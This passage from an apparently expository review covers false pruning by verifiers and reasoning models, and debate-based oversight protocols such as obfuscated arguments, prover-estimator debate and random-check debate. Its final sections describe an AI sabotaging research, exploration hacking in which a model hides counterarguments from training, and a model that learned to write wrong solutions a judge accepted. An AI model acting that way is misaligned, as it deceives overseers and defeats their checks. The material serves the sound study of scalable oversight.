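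*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a similar pattern in systems that use one model to check another's answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a generator with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. On hard MATH problems, it accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, while the stronger GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. Together, these figures imply that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct answers, though the samples were small. A verifier that seems very good at catching errors can evidently still reject many correct answers.

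### Keeping more than the top scorers

The simplest remedy is to follow the scores less strictly. Yu and colleagues replaced the fixed cut with random sampling that favored higher-scoring candidates, and measured how often at least one viable branch survived. This rate rose by at most 2 percentage points on GSM8K, but by up to 11.2 on unfamiliar level 5 problems. The 11.2-point gain came from the setting that gave the scores the least weight. On these problems, eight candidates chosen almost at random were more likely to include a viable one than the verifier's top eight.

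The researchers also tried finishing each partial solution once and having the verifier score the result. Using only this score improved the survival of viable branches by 1.7 to 6.0 points. They measured both remedies at individual cuts, so it is unclear how much either would improve the final answers.

A near-random choice may do well because high-scoring candidates often resemble each other. If the verifier overrates one line of reasoning, it will probably overrate several versions of it, and these can fill every place. Joo and Klabjan's maximin search tries to prevent this. It assumes that similar candidates have similar scoring errors, and keeps the set whose total value would be highest if those errors were as unfavourable as possible. In practice, it chooses the set $S$ that maximises

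$$\sum_{i\in S}s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in S}k_{ij}}$$

Here $s_i$ is a candidate's score, $k_{ij}$ is the similarity of two candidates on a scale from 0 to 1, and $B$ is set higher when the scores are considered less reliable. Suppose the search can keep two candidates and $B$ is 0.2. Two almost identical candidates that each score 0.90 have a total of $1.80-0.2\sqrt{4}=1.40$. Replacing one of them with an entirely different candidate that scores 0.80 gives a total of $1.70-0.2\sqrt{2}\approx1.42$, so the search keeps the different candidate, which ordinary beam search would have deleted.

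Joo and Klabjan tested this with two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. They report average relative gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary beam search. The largest gains come from two sets of only 30 competition problems, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an 88% improvement. On the larger sets, GSM8K and MATH-500, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4. Still, maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons, which included best-of-N, and it added less than 1% to the running time. It also lost less accuracy when they added random noise to the scores. At one noise level, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%, though this test used only 100 problems.

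Another approach is to identify the less reliable scores. Song and colleagues score each partial solution several times, randomly switching off parts of the PRM each time. If the scores vary widely, the step is probably unlike anything in the PRM's training data. In the earlier example, the wrong step's scores had a variance of 0.032, and the correct step's 0.001. The search gives an uncertain candidate extra scoring passes if an optimistic estimate of its value comes close to the best reliable score. This rescued the correct step with the unusual wording. Scoring passes are quick, and about 18 of them take as long as generating one new step.

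Over the 15 combinations of language model and PRM, this method averaged 70.6% on MATH-500, against 68.8% for the best existing method. A version that learned how to divide its budget reached about 72.4%. The benefit was greatest where the PRM was a poor match for the language model. For Llama 3.1 8B with the Math-Shepherd PRM, removing the uncertainty estimate reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 57.7%. For Qwen2.5 7B with a PRM from its own family, accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 85.6%. But the method can't help when a PRM consistently gives a correct step the same low score. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that repeated scores average out to the true value, and an error shared by all the scores would violate that assumption.

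### Adding a second opinion

A different verifier might catch what the first one misses, but the benefit depends on how the overseer combines their verdicts. Suppose three verifiers each reject 15% of correct answers and accept 5% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the overseer keeps only answers that all three accept, almost no wrong answers get through, but 39% of the correct ones are lost. If the overseer discards only answers that all three reject, just 0.3% of correct answers are lost, but 14% of the wrong ones remain. This second rule suits early pruning, where later checks can still catch a wrong answer, while requiring all three to accept suits final approval of a plan that could do serious harm.

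Verifiers with shared blind spots provide much less protection than these figures suggest. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability of passing a check, the same for every verifier in the group. Suppose that probability averages 10%. If it were the same for all wrong answers, three checks in a row would let through one in a thousand. But if half of that 10% comes from answers that pass every check, about 5% of wrong answers get through, however many checks the overseer adds. Likewise, either rule will prune a correct answer that looks wrong to every verifier.

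An overseer can test for this overlap before relying on a second model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes one such test, which uses questions about medical images. The test gives each verifier answers already known to be wrong, hides which model wrote them, and compares how often it accepts its own errors with how often it accepts other models' errors. For pruning, the overseer would also need to test how often the verifier rejects correct answers with unusual reasoning. Zhou and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found that checks by a model from a different family were particularly effective. This is compatible with the results of Goel and colleagues, since models from different developers can share many mistakes and still share fewer than closely related models do.

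Changing the verifier's input may also make its judgement more independent. Kuang and colleagues noticed that verifiers tend to accept whatever a solution claims about a picture. If the solution describes a graph as a parabola, their verifier first sends a separate tool an open question, such as what shape the graph has, and then compares the answer with the claim. On a test of step-by-step checking, their version with 8 billion parameters scored 61.7 out of 100, and an earlier PRM of the same size scored 55.9. Much of that gain may come from using a newer model, because Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.1 when simply prompted to check the steps. The method made more difference at 2 billion parameters, where it scored 60.3 and the corresponding Qwen model scored 51.1.

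## Models that reject their own lines of reasoning

A reasoning model without a separate verifier has to evaluate its own partial solutions. It may pursue an approach for a while, then abandon it as hopeless and start another, without producing a score that shows how close the decision was. If the abandoned approach was viable, dropping it was a false prune.

### A crossword solver that rejected real words

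Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, built an early system of this kind around GPT-4 and tested it on 20 five-by-five crosswords. The system filled in one word at a time. After each word, GPT-4 considered whether the letters in place still allowed an answer to every remaining clue. If it judged even one clue "impossible", the search dropped that partial grid, along with everything that would have followed from it, and went back a step. After at most 100 steps, it submitted the grid it had filled in furthest. The researchers then switched the pruning off:

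| | With pruning | Without pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct words in the submitted grids | 60% | 41.5% |
| Puzzles where the search reached the solution | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Puzzles where it submitted the solution | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Pruning helped overall, because it kept the search from using its 100 steps on hopeless grids. But the unpruned search reached the solutions to four puzzles, three of which the pruned search could not solve within 100 steps. One likely reason is that GPT-4 failed to recognize some of the rare words that crosswords use. It classified "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda", and it sometimes labeled words "impossible" in a puzzle that the search had already solved. The search dropped a grid over a single doubtful clue, so one unfamiliar word could rule out every correct partial grid in which its clue was still open.

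Keeping several partial solutions gives some protection against discarding the right one. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The system solved 45% of 100 such puzzles when it kept only the best partial solution at each step, and 74% when it kept five.

### Why wrong rejections compound

A model can also make the opposite mistake and continue with a line that is a dead end. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, proved that the two mistakes have very different consequences. A search that fails to recognise a dead end will, at worst, explore everything beneath it and then backtrack, so the wasted work can't exceed the total size of the dead branches it entered, and it can still find the right answer. A search that permanently drops a viable branch may never find the answer, however long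 it runs.

Suppose only one path leads to the solution, and the model has $M$ opportunities to give up along the way. If it wrongly does so with an independent probability $\alpha$ each time, the chance that the path survives is

$$(1-\alpha)^M$$

With a false-prune rate of 2% and 50 decisions, the chance of keeping the correct path is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. To keep it 90% of the time, the rate would have to be about 0.2%, or about 0.1% with 100 decisions. The tolerable rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of decisions.

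The researchers measured the effect on satisfiability problems, which ask for a true or false value for each of 50 variables so that every condition on a list holds. An exact solver told the search whether each branch was dead, and the researchers reversed its verdicts at random:

| Rate of reversed verdicts | Problems solved when the search dropped viable branches | Problems solved when it missed dead ends |
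|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 100% |
| 5% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% | 100% |
| 20% | 56% | 100% |
| 30% | 17% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

The losses are much smaller than the formula for a single path predicts. With about 20 decisions on a path, a 10% false-prune rate would leave the path intact only 12% of the time, yet the search solved 89% of the problems. Most problems evidently had several routes to a solution, so the search could lose one and still succeed. The same kind of collapse occurred with 100 variables and in graph colouring, where the search must colour 30 connected points so that no two neighbours match.

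Despite the results in the last column, the search still needed some early pruning. When it backtracked only after reaching a contradiction, it solved about 51% of the problems before its budget ran out. Recognising half of the dead ends early was enough to solve them all.

Learning to recognise dead branches is hard. Phua and colleagues trained two small networks to predict which branches were dead before any contradiction appeared. At some settings the networks never intervened, and at others they dropped so many viable branches that the search solved fewer problems than before. The training records contained few of the difficult positions that the search reached.

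The same researchers found that a model's decisions can depend on how it arrived at a position. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on complete records of past searches, then showed them the same partial solution after two different histories. The model's preferred next action changed in 29% of 28,420 pairs. Whether a branch is viable depends only on its current state, so the history should not affect the decision to backtrack, although some of the changes concerned which variable to try next instead. When the researchers blocked the model's access to its earlier decisions, the disagreements disappeared. They suggest that language models might benefit from clearing the transcript and restating the current position before each decision, but they have not tested this.

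These networks had about 6 million parameters, and ordinary software handled much of the logic. A language model can also return to a line of reasoning it has dropped, so the compounding depends on how often it does.

### How often a reasoning model drops a good line

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,718 chains of reasoning by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The tasks were logic-grid puzzles, the Game of 24 and planning problems such as stacking blocks in a given order. A second language model labelled what each step did, and a program used the labels to build a tree of the reasoning. Because the tasks have exact rules, the program could also check whether a correct solution was still reachable from each point.

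In their terms, a *false rejection* occurs when the model rejects, for a false reason, a hypothesis that could still lead to a correct solution. A *branch abandonment* occurs when it leaves such a hypothesis unfinished, even if it later returns to it. In one example, the model had to make 24 from 1, 7, 8 and 12. It proposed multiplying 12 by 2 and looked for a way to make 2 from 1 and 7, leaving out the 8. A few steps later it moved on to 12 − 8, although 12 × (8 − 7 + 1) would have worked.

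| Task | Chains with a false rejection | Rejected lines the model returned to | Chains with an abandonment | Abandoned lines the model returned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic grids | 20% | 21% | 44% | 43% |
| Game of 24 | 11% | 18% | 60% | 71% |
| Planning | 52% | 1.5% | 38% | 22% |

Across all three tasks, 30% of chains contained a false rejection and 47% an abandonment. False rejections were much more often permanent, since the model returned to only 5% of the lines it had wrongly rejected. The model spent 37.5% of the chain on other lines after the median false rejection, and 20.8% after the median abandonment.

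Both mistakes were only weakly associated with wrong answers. Among chains of the same length on the same task, the odds of a wrong answer were 0.87 times as high with a false rejection as without one, and 1.07 times as high with an abandonment. This fits the satisfiability results at low error rates, where the search usually had another route to a solution. But comparing chains of equal length hides some of the harm, because a long detour wastes computation and can use up the model's allowance before it reaches an answer.

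The figure for abandonments is probably too high. Four language-model researchers reviewed a sample of steps the program had flagged as abandoned hypotheses or subgoals, and confirmed only 14 of the 44 they could judge. They also confirmed 8 of 11 steps in a group that combined false rejections with other false checks, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

Using larger models may not be enough to solve the problem. On a matched set of questions, false rejections per step roughly halved between the versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, but did not clearly fall between 8 billion and 32 billion. The rate of abandonments did not change with either increase in size. All of these models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Li and colleagues tested no other model family.

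Li and colleagues did not measure how much fixing these mistakes would help, and they describe their remedies as untested. They estimated that only about 2% of a group of chains that hit the length limit would have finished if the model had not written the flagged steps. However, this estimate counts only the step where the model left a good line of reasoning and ignores the detour that followed, so it provides little evidence about the value of keeping the model on that line.

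One existing remedy penalises words such as "alternatively", which often mark a change of approach. About half of the changes marked this way abandoned a line of reasoning that could no longer lead to a solution, so a general penalty would discourage good decisions about as often as bad ones. Li and colleagues propose applying the penalty only until the model has reached a verdict on its current line. In the Game of 24, the model often abandoned a line by starting a new calculation before it had judged or built on that line's last result.

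### Rejecting a line only with a checkable reason

A stricter approach lets a search permanently drop a line of reasoning only if it identifies a conflict that makes success impossible. *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models, borrowing a method from conventional constraint solvers. The model proposes one decision at a time in a structured form, and an external checker passes it, rejects it or returns "unknown". To reject a decision, the checker must supply a conflict core, which is a set of decisions that cannot all appear in any valid solution.

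The paper's example uses the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6 in the Game of 24. Suppose the model first adds 1 and 3 to make 4, then adds the other 4 to 6 to make 10, and finally adds the two results to make 14. An ordinary search would go back one step and try something else with the 4 and the 10. The checker instead tries every way of combining 4, 4 and 6, finds that none makes 24, and returns the first addition alone as the core. The search then jumps straight back to that decision and can reach the unlikely-looking solution 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4).

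The search also stores each core. If a later line contains the same combination of decisions, in any order, the search skips it without calling the checker again. This is exact pruning, like alpha-beta. On 500 graph-colouring problems with 30 points, the median number of checks was 134.5, compared with 223.5 for a search that always went back one step. Both methods solved every problem.

Song, Xu and colleagues proved that their search never prunes a valid solution, and finds one whenever one exists, under these conditions:

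- Every stored core is a genuine conflict.
- The checker never rejects the beginning of a valid solution.
- The number of options and steps is finite.
- The model eventually proposes every legal option at a point it revisits.
- The final test accepts exactly the valid solutions.
- The search doesn't run out of budget.

The first two conditions depend on a sound checker. A faulty one could do more harm than an ordinary false prune, which loses one branch, because a false core would make the search reject the same combination everywhere. So the search never stores a language model's opinion about what went wrong as a core. An "unknown" verdict can't prune anything either, so the search may continue with a doubtful line until a final test.

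They compared this method with Tree of Thoughts on school and competition mathematics, the Game of 24, block stacking and programming. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved an average of 75.9% of the problems, compared with 72.5% for Tree of Thoughts, and needed 10.9 checks per problem instead of 18.6. With Qwen3-8B, it solved 84.2% compared with 81.8%, using 12.0 checks instead of 19.0. The gains were 3 to 6 percentage points in the Game of 24 and block stacking, where a program can check every step exactly, but only 0.6 to 3.2 points in the other tasks, where many steps were marked "unknown".

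The improvement depended on identifying which decisions caused a failure. When the checker attributed every failure to the entire line of reasoning, a true but unhelpful explanation, average success with Qwen2.5-7B fell from 75.9% to 71.8%. A version that used uncertified guesses about the cause only as guidance scored 74.9% but needed almost a third more checks.

The full guarantee did not apply to these language-model tests. The model proposed only four options per decision, and the search could run at most 32 checks, so it could miss an answer that the model never proposed or hit the limit before reaching the answer. The researchers also leave auditing the soundness of the cores to future work.

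### What an overseer can learn about the rejected lines

An overseer who sees only a final answer learns almost nothing about what the model rejected. In the ARBOR data, false rejections were about as common behind correct answers as behind wrong ones, so a correct answer is not evidence that the model prunes well. A model that submits a wrong answer may also have found the right one along the way. Depending on the task, between 15% and 31% of the failed chains contained a complete and correct solution that the model did not submit. The 31% figure is for the Game of 24, where a program could recover those answers by testing every complete expression in the transcript.

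An overseer who can check the surviving line on its own does not need to see the rejected ones. For example, an overseer can confirm that 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4) makes 24 without seeing the failed attempts. But a claim that a puzzle has no solution, that a plan is the best one available or that no serious objection exists depends on the rejected lines. These lines can make up most of the model's reasoning. Even when Qwen3-8B answered correctly, the steps that did not lead to its answer took up 38% of the text on logic grids, 64% in the Game of 24 and 86% in planning.

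The full transcript is better, but it can still leave the overseer unsure whether an abandoned line of reasoning was workable. In the Game of 24, the model explicitly ruled out a line in only about a tenth of the cases where it abandoned one. In 11 cases, the researchers who reviewed ARBOR's output could not tell from the text whether the abandoned line was still workable. After seeing a record of what the line had established and whether the program considered it viable, they settled nine of the 11, though they disagreed with the program on two. A summary of the position each time the model changes course would therefore help a reviewer more than the raw text.

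Even when the model gives a reason for dropping a line of reasoning, the real reason may be different. Song, Xu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. A certified core avoids this problem because whether it is a genuine conflict doesn't depend on how the model found it. The overseer can recheck a list of cores without repeating the search.

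Where no such certificate is possible, an overseer can still estimate how often the model drops viable lines. Sampling the rejected lines and counting how many were good can mislead. In the satisfiability experiment, 23% of rejections were mistakes even though the false-prune rate was only about 2%, because viable branches greatly outnumbered dead ones. The search still solved 99% of the problems.

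A better test uses problems with known answers. The overseer gives the model partial solutions that lead to the answer and counts how often it rejects them. If the model accepts 150 independent examples in a row, the overseer can be 95% confident that its false-prune rate on such problems is below 2%. On a task with only one path to the answer and 50 decisions along it, the model could still lose the answer nearly two-thirds of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 examples without a mistake. The examples would need to include correct lines of reasoning that look wrong at first, since the model is most likely to reject those.

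## Debates that examine one line of argument

When a reasoning model drops one of its own lines of thought, no one is there to object, whereas debate adds an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through zero-sum debates judged by a human. The judge hears only one line of argument and leaves the rest unexamined, so the method is limited by how well the debaters choose what to raise.

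### Why one line can stand in for the tree

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first debater says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply left that it expects to change the judge's mind. Neither side has to compare beaches or temperatures, or review the other destinations. If there were a better destination than Alaska, the second debater could win by naming it, so the first debater's best strategy is to open with the best destination.

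Debaters explore the possible replies and work out the minimax value, as a program does in a game-tree search, and show the judge only the line of argument that results. Each has an incentive to steer towards the other's weakest claim, because the rules let a debater win by refuting any one claim. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The right first move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but one game between two strong players is evidence about which move was better, and a novice can count the score. Their hope for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

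The mathematical version calls the debaters Alice and Bob. Let $H$ be the judge's verdict on question $q$ after hearing all their statements. With perfect play, Alice wins if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\ H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

Alice can open with a statement that leaves her an answer to whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues proved that a fast but limited judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if they take an astronomical amount of time.

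One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers, and gives a separate count for each half. If the total is wrong, either at least one of the two counts is wrong or they don't add up to the total. Bob picks a half to dispute, Alice splits it again, and after 20 rounds a single number is left. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

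This works only if Bob knows which half to dispute. Suppose Alice's count is wrong about one number. If Bob guesses, the debate reaches that number about once in a million attempts. If he picks the faulty half 95% of the time, the debate still reaches it only 36% of the time, because he has to be right in all 20 rounds. Picking the half without the error is a false prune, as in other searches, because every remaining count is then correct and Alice wins with a false total.

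Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name a false digit in advance. When the liar could change its answer during the debate, accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

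These debaters were unusually thorough critics. They followed 10,000 trial lines before each move, could consult the judge throughout, and gave every pixel the same prior, so no learned expectation discouraged them from making an unlikely choice. A debater that relies on trained instincts might do worse. Irving and colleagues worried that two debaters might learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer met any, so that the first to lie again would win.

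### When neither side can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates between people about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They called this an obfuscated argument.

A dishonest debater can use elementary logic to hide the flaw in an argument. Suppose the conclusion $F$ is false. The debater picks a related statement $A$ that seems about as likely to be true as false, and claims both that $A$ is true and that $A$ implies $F$. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true. If nobody can tell whether $A$ is true, nobody knows which claim to attack. The debater can then split each claim again in a similar way. Ten rounds produce 1,024 small claims, of which only one may be false, so an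 honest opponent who picks a path at random will find it about once in a thousand debates.

Suppose, for example, that a large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the range of possible factors into intervals, and assert that each interval contains no factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but finding a false one would require factoring the number, which is hard enough that encryption systems rely on it. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this argument because it looks so unlike an honest proof. However, they could construct less suspicious arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

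The judge also cannot reject every long argument in which the critic suspects an error, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano sketched two honest arguments that had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree filled in, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single small claim to decide correctly. A dishonest critic can say that such an argument contains a mistake that is hard to find, which is also what an honest critic says about an obfuscated argument. The judge therefore risks rejecting correct answers by believing the critic and accepting false ones by believing the other side.

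Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust a large argument only if random checks would expose a flaw. The argument must either be small enough for random checks to find a single mistake, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if it contains many mistakes.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

One response came from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), who designed protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that require only a moderate amount of computation from an honest debater, even if the dishonest one uses vastly more. The judge has less to read, but the debaters still have to write out the full argument in a form that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version can be too long for an AI to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

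Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to following a single line of argument but changed who chooses it. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim to debate further and earns a reward for showing that Bob's probability is too high or too low, with a larger reward for a larger error.

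Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice does the same one level down, Bob is off by about one point. Alice earns very little this way, so a flaw that nobody can find helps Bob, whereas it helped Alice in the original form of debate.

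The same rule can defeat a true argument. Bob may assign modest doubts to many sub-claims, and if the conclusion needs all of them, those doubts add up to a strong case against it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only when the argument is stable. An argument is stable for a number $\rho$ if the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. When a true answer has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. The researchers accept losing some correct answers to avoid approving dangerous ones, because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when they are unstable.

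The method also has practical limits. The bound on Bob's computation grows in proportion to $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims at each step. For ten sub-claims, that factor is more than a billion. The protection against a dishonest prover holds only on average over many questions. A 2025 version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are listed as authors on the July 2026 version.

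### Choosing what to check at random

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then produced a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI that has written a social science paper. Suppose everyone agrees that one of the paper's assumptions is justified if most of the 99 published studies on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim, even if he doesn't know which ones are false.

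If Alice claims only 50 supporting studies, a single false one is enough to overturn the majority. A random check then has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and Bob can be certain only after checking all 50. Fewer supporting studies mean a weaker margin, and a weaker margin makes errors easier to hide:

| Studies Alice says support the assumption | False claims there must be if the assumption is unjustified | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity $\rho$ |
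|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

Bob has a 96% chance of catching an error if he checks ten different studies out of 66 claimed, but he would need to check 48 to have the same chance if only 50 were claimed.

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, $\rho$. To calculate it, Bob gives every sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the sub-claims under that rule. In the example with 66 studies, each study gets a weight of 1/17, since 17 errors are needed to overturn the conclusion, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1 in $\rho$ chance of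 picking an error from any given set that could overturn the conclusion. The weights can be unequal, so the method also works when some sub-claims matter more than others.

A full debate repeats this at each level:

1. Alice answers the question, breaks the answer into $q$ sub-claims and says which are true. A rule agreed in advance combines them, and Alice loses if the result doesn't match the answer.
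2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random using the weights, and Alice has to defend that one in the same way.
4. After $d$ levels, a human judges the last sub-claim directly. Alice wins if the judge agrees with what Alice said about it.

If Alice's original answer is false, each draw has at least a 1 in $\rho$ chance of picking another false claim, so Alice loses a single debate with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. An honest Alice whose argument stays within the limit always wins, so the debate can be repeated, and one loss is enough to reject the answer.

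With $\rho=4$ and three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so about 190 debates are enough to catch it 95% of the time. If every claim has 99 sub-claims, the full tree has $q^d=99^3$, or about 970,000, claims at the bottom. But if the argument is as delicate as the one with 50 studies, $\rho^d$ is 125,000, and catching a false answer 95% of the time takes about 374,000 debates. The overseer can avoid needing so many by setting a smaller maximum for $\rho$, but will then reject more correct answers.

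Li, Xun and colleagues also proved that no other debate protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, able to ask for verdicts but not to inspect how people reach them. When every step has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and all the questions at the bottom are different, being right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ takes at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ human judgements. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, 95% reliability takes at least 58 judgements. The limit applies even when Bob is honest, helps the judge and can see the entire tree. It includes the judgements Bob uses as well as the judge's, so an overseer can't avoid it by giving Bob the work.

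This protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Bob's strategy is the same whatever Alice does, which should make it easier to train. The protocol's guarantee also applies to each question, while average performance can be excellent even if a protocol fails on a few rare questions. This matters if those rare failures occur on the dangerous plans.

### Which plans are hard to check

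Applying this measure to the safety of plans is an inference, but it suggests that random checking saves the least effort on arguments where one hidden flaw does the most harm. The claim that a plan is safe often means that every one of its steps is safe, so one bad step makes the claim false. For a plan with 100 steps, $\rho$ is 100, and checking one step at random has only a 1 in 100 chance of finding a single bad step. The same is true of a mathematical proof with 100 steps if every step is essential.

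A plan with independent safeguards is much easier to check. Suppose harm occurs only if all three of its safeguards fail, and Alice says that all three work. If the plan is unsafe, all three claims must be false, so $\rho$ is 1 and checking any one of them exposes the problem. An overseer could therefore ask for plans whose safety doesn't depend on every step going right. This would rule out some good plans, including any that are safe but can't be made redundant.

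### Random draws and trained critics

Li, Xun and colleagues did not test their protocol on language models, so comparing it with a trained critic is also an inference. A good critic would check the weakest-looking sub-claims first, and would usually find a mistake faster than a random draw. But if Alice has learned what looks weak to the critic and hides the 17 false claims among the most respectable studies, a critic that checks the ten weakest-looking studies will find nothing. Repeating the debate won't help, because the critic will choose the same ten, whereas each new random draw has a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim.

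An overseer could use both the critic and random draws by tossing a coin at the start of each debate to choose between them. This would only halve the guarantee, from 1 in 64 to 1 in 128 in the earlier example, and the critic could still find flaws more quickly in half the debates. Tossing a new coin at every level would reduce the guarantee to 1 in 512, because the coin would have to select the random draw at all three levels.

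A critic might also know the decisive objection and keep quiet about it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat this as a major gap in the case for debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They imagine a procedure, too large to carry out, that would expand every argument and counterargument and have a human judge every line. Debate is meant to give nearly the same answers while following only one line.

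A debate that examines one line of argument can work only if training teaches the debaters to find and use the best arguments. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might conceal a good counterargument by never using it. This would be a deliberate generation failure, and the debate would look normal because neither the judge nor the opponent would see what was missing.

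The sketch therefore requires "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models have not missed strategies that would have earned much higher rewards. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees. One of their suggestions is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against it. If Bob finds no new way to reduce Alice's reward, Alice's earlier success probably didn't depend on Bob underperforming. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model and check whether the best of them would have earned more. Either test could miss an objection if finding it takes a skill that the retrained Bob or the trusted model lacks.

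Random draws avoid part of this problem because an ordinary program can make them, so the choice of sub-claim doesn't depend on a critic who might withhold objections. However, the human then has to judge the final sub-claim without a critic's help, and Alice still decides how to break down each claim.

The sketch also assumes that a few mistakes are tolerable. The research agent works in an isolated data centre, and its training through debate continues while it is in use. A version of the model debates each finished research paper several times, and people use the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that this would be enough where one bad action could be catastrophic. Repeating the debate adds little if the debaters overlook the same flaw each time, just as verifiers with shared blind spots add little to one another.

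### Critics in training

The experiments so far use short exchanges about answers that the judge can read in full. They show whether a critic helps a weaker judge, but they don't test whether a critic can find one flaw deep in a very large argument.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions, and training used no other measure of correctness. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, arguing that each solution was wrong, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

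Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the true answers. The gain is small, but the stability may matter more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and need a method that doesn't deteriorate if they train for too long.

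These results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long responses. The model could already solve more than half of such problems, so the judge was probably rejecting many correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and found that all three prevented this. They acknowledge that a limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle point. If an objection needs 300 words, the limit prunes it before the judge can consider it.

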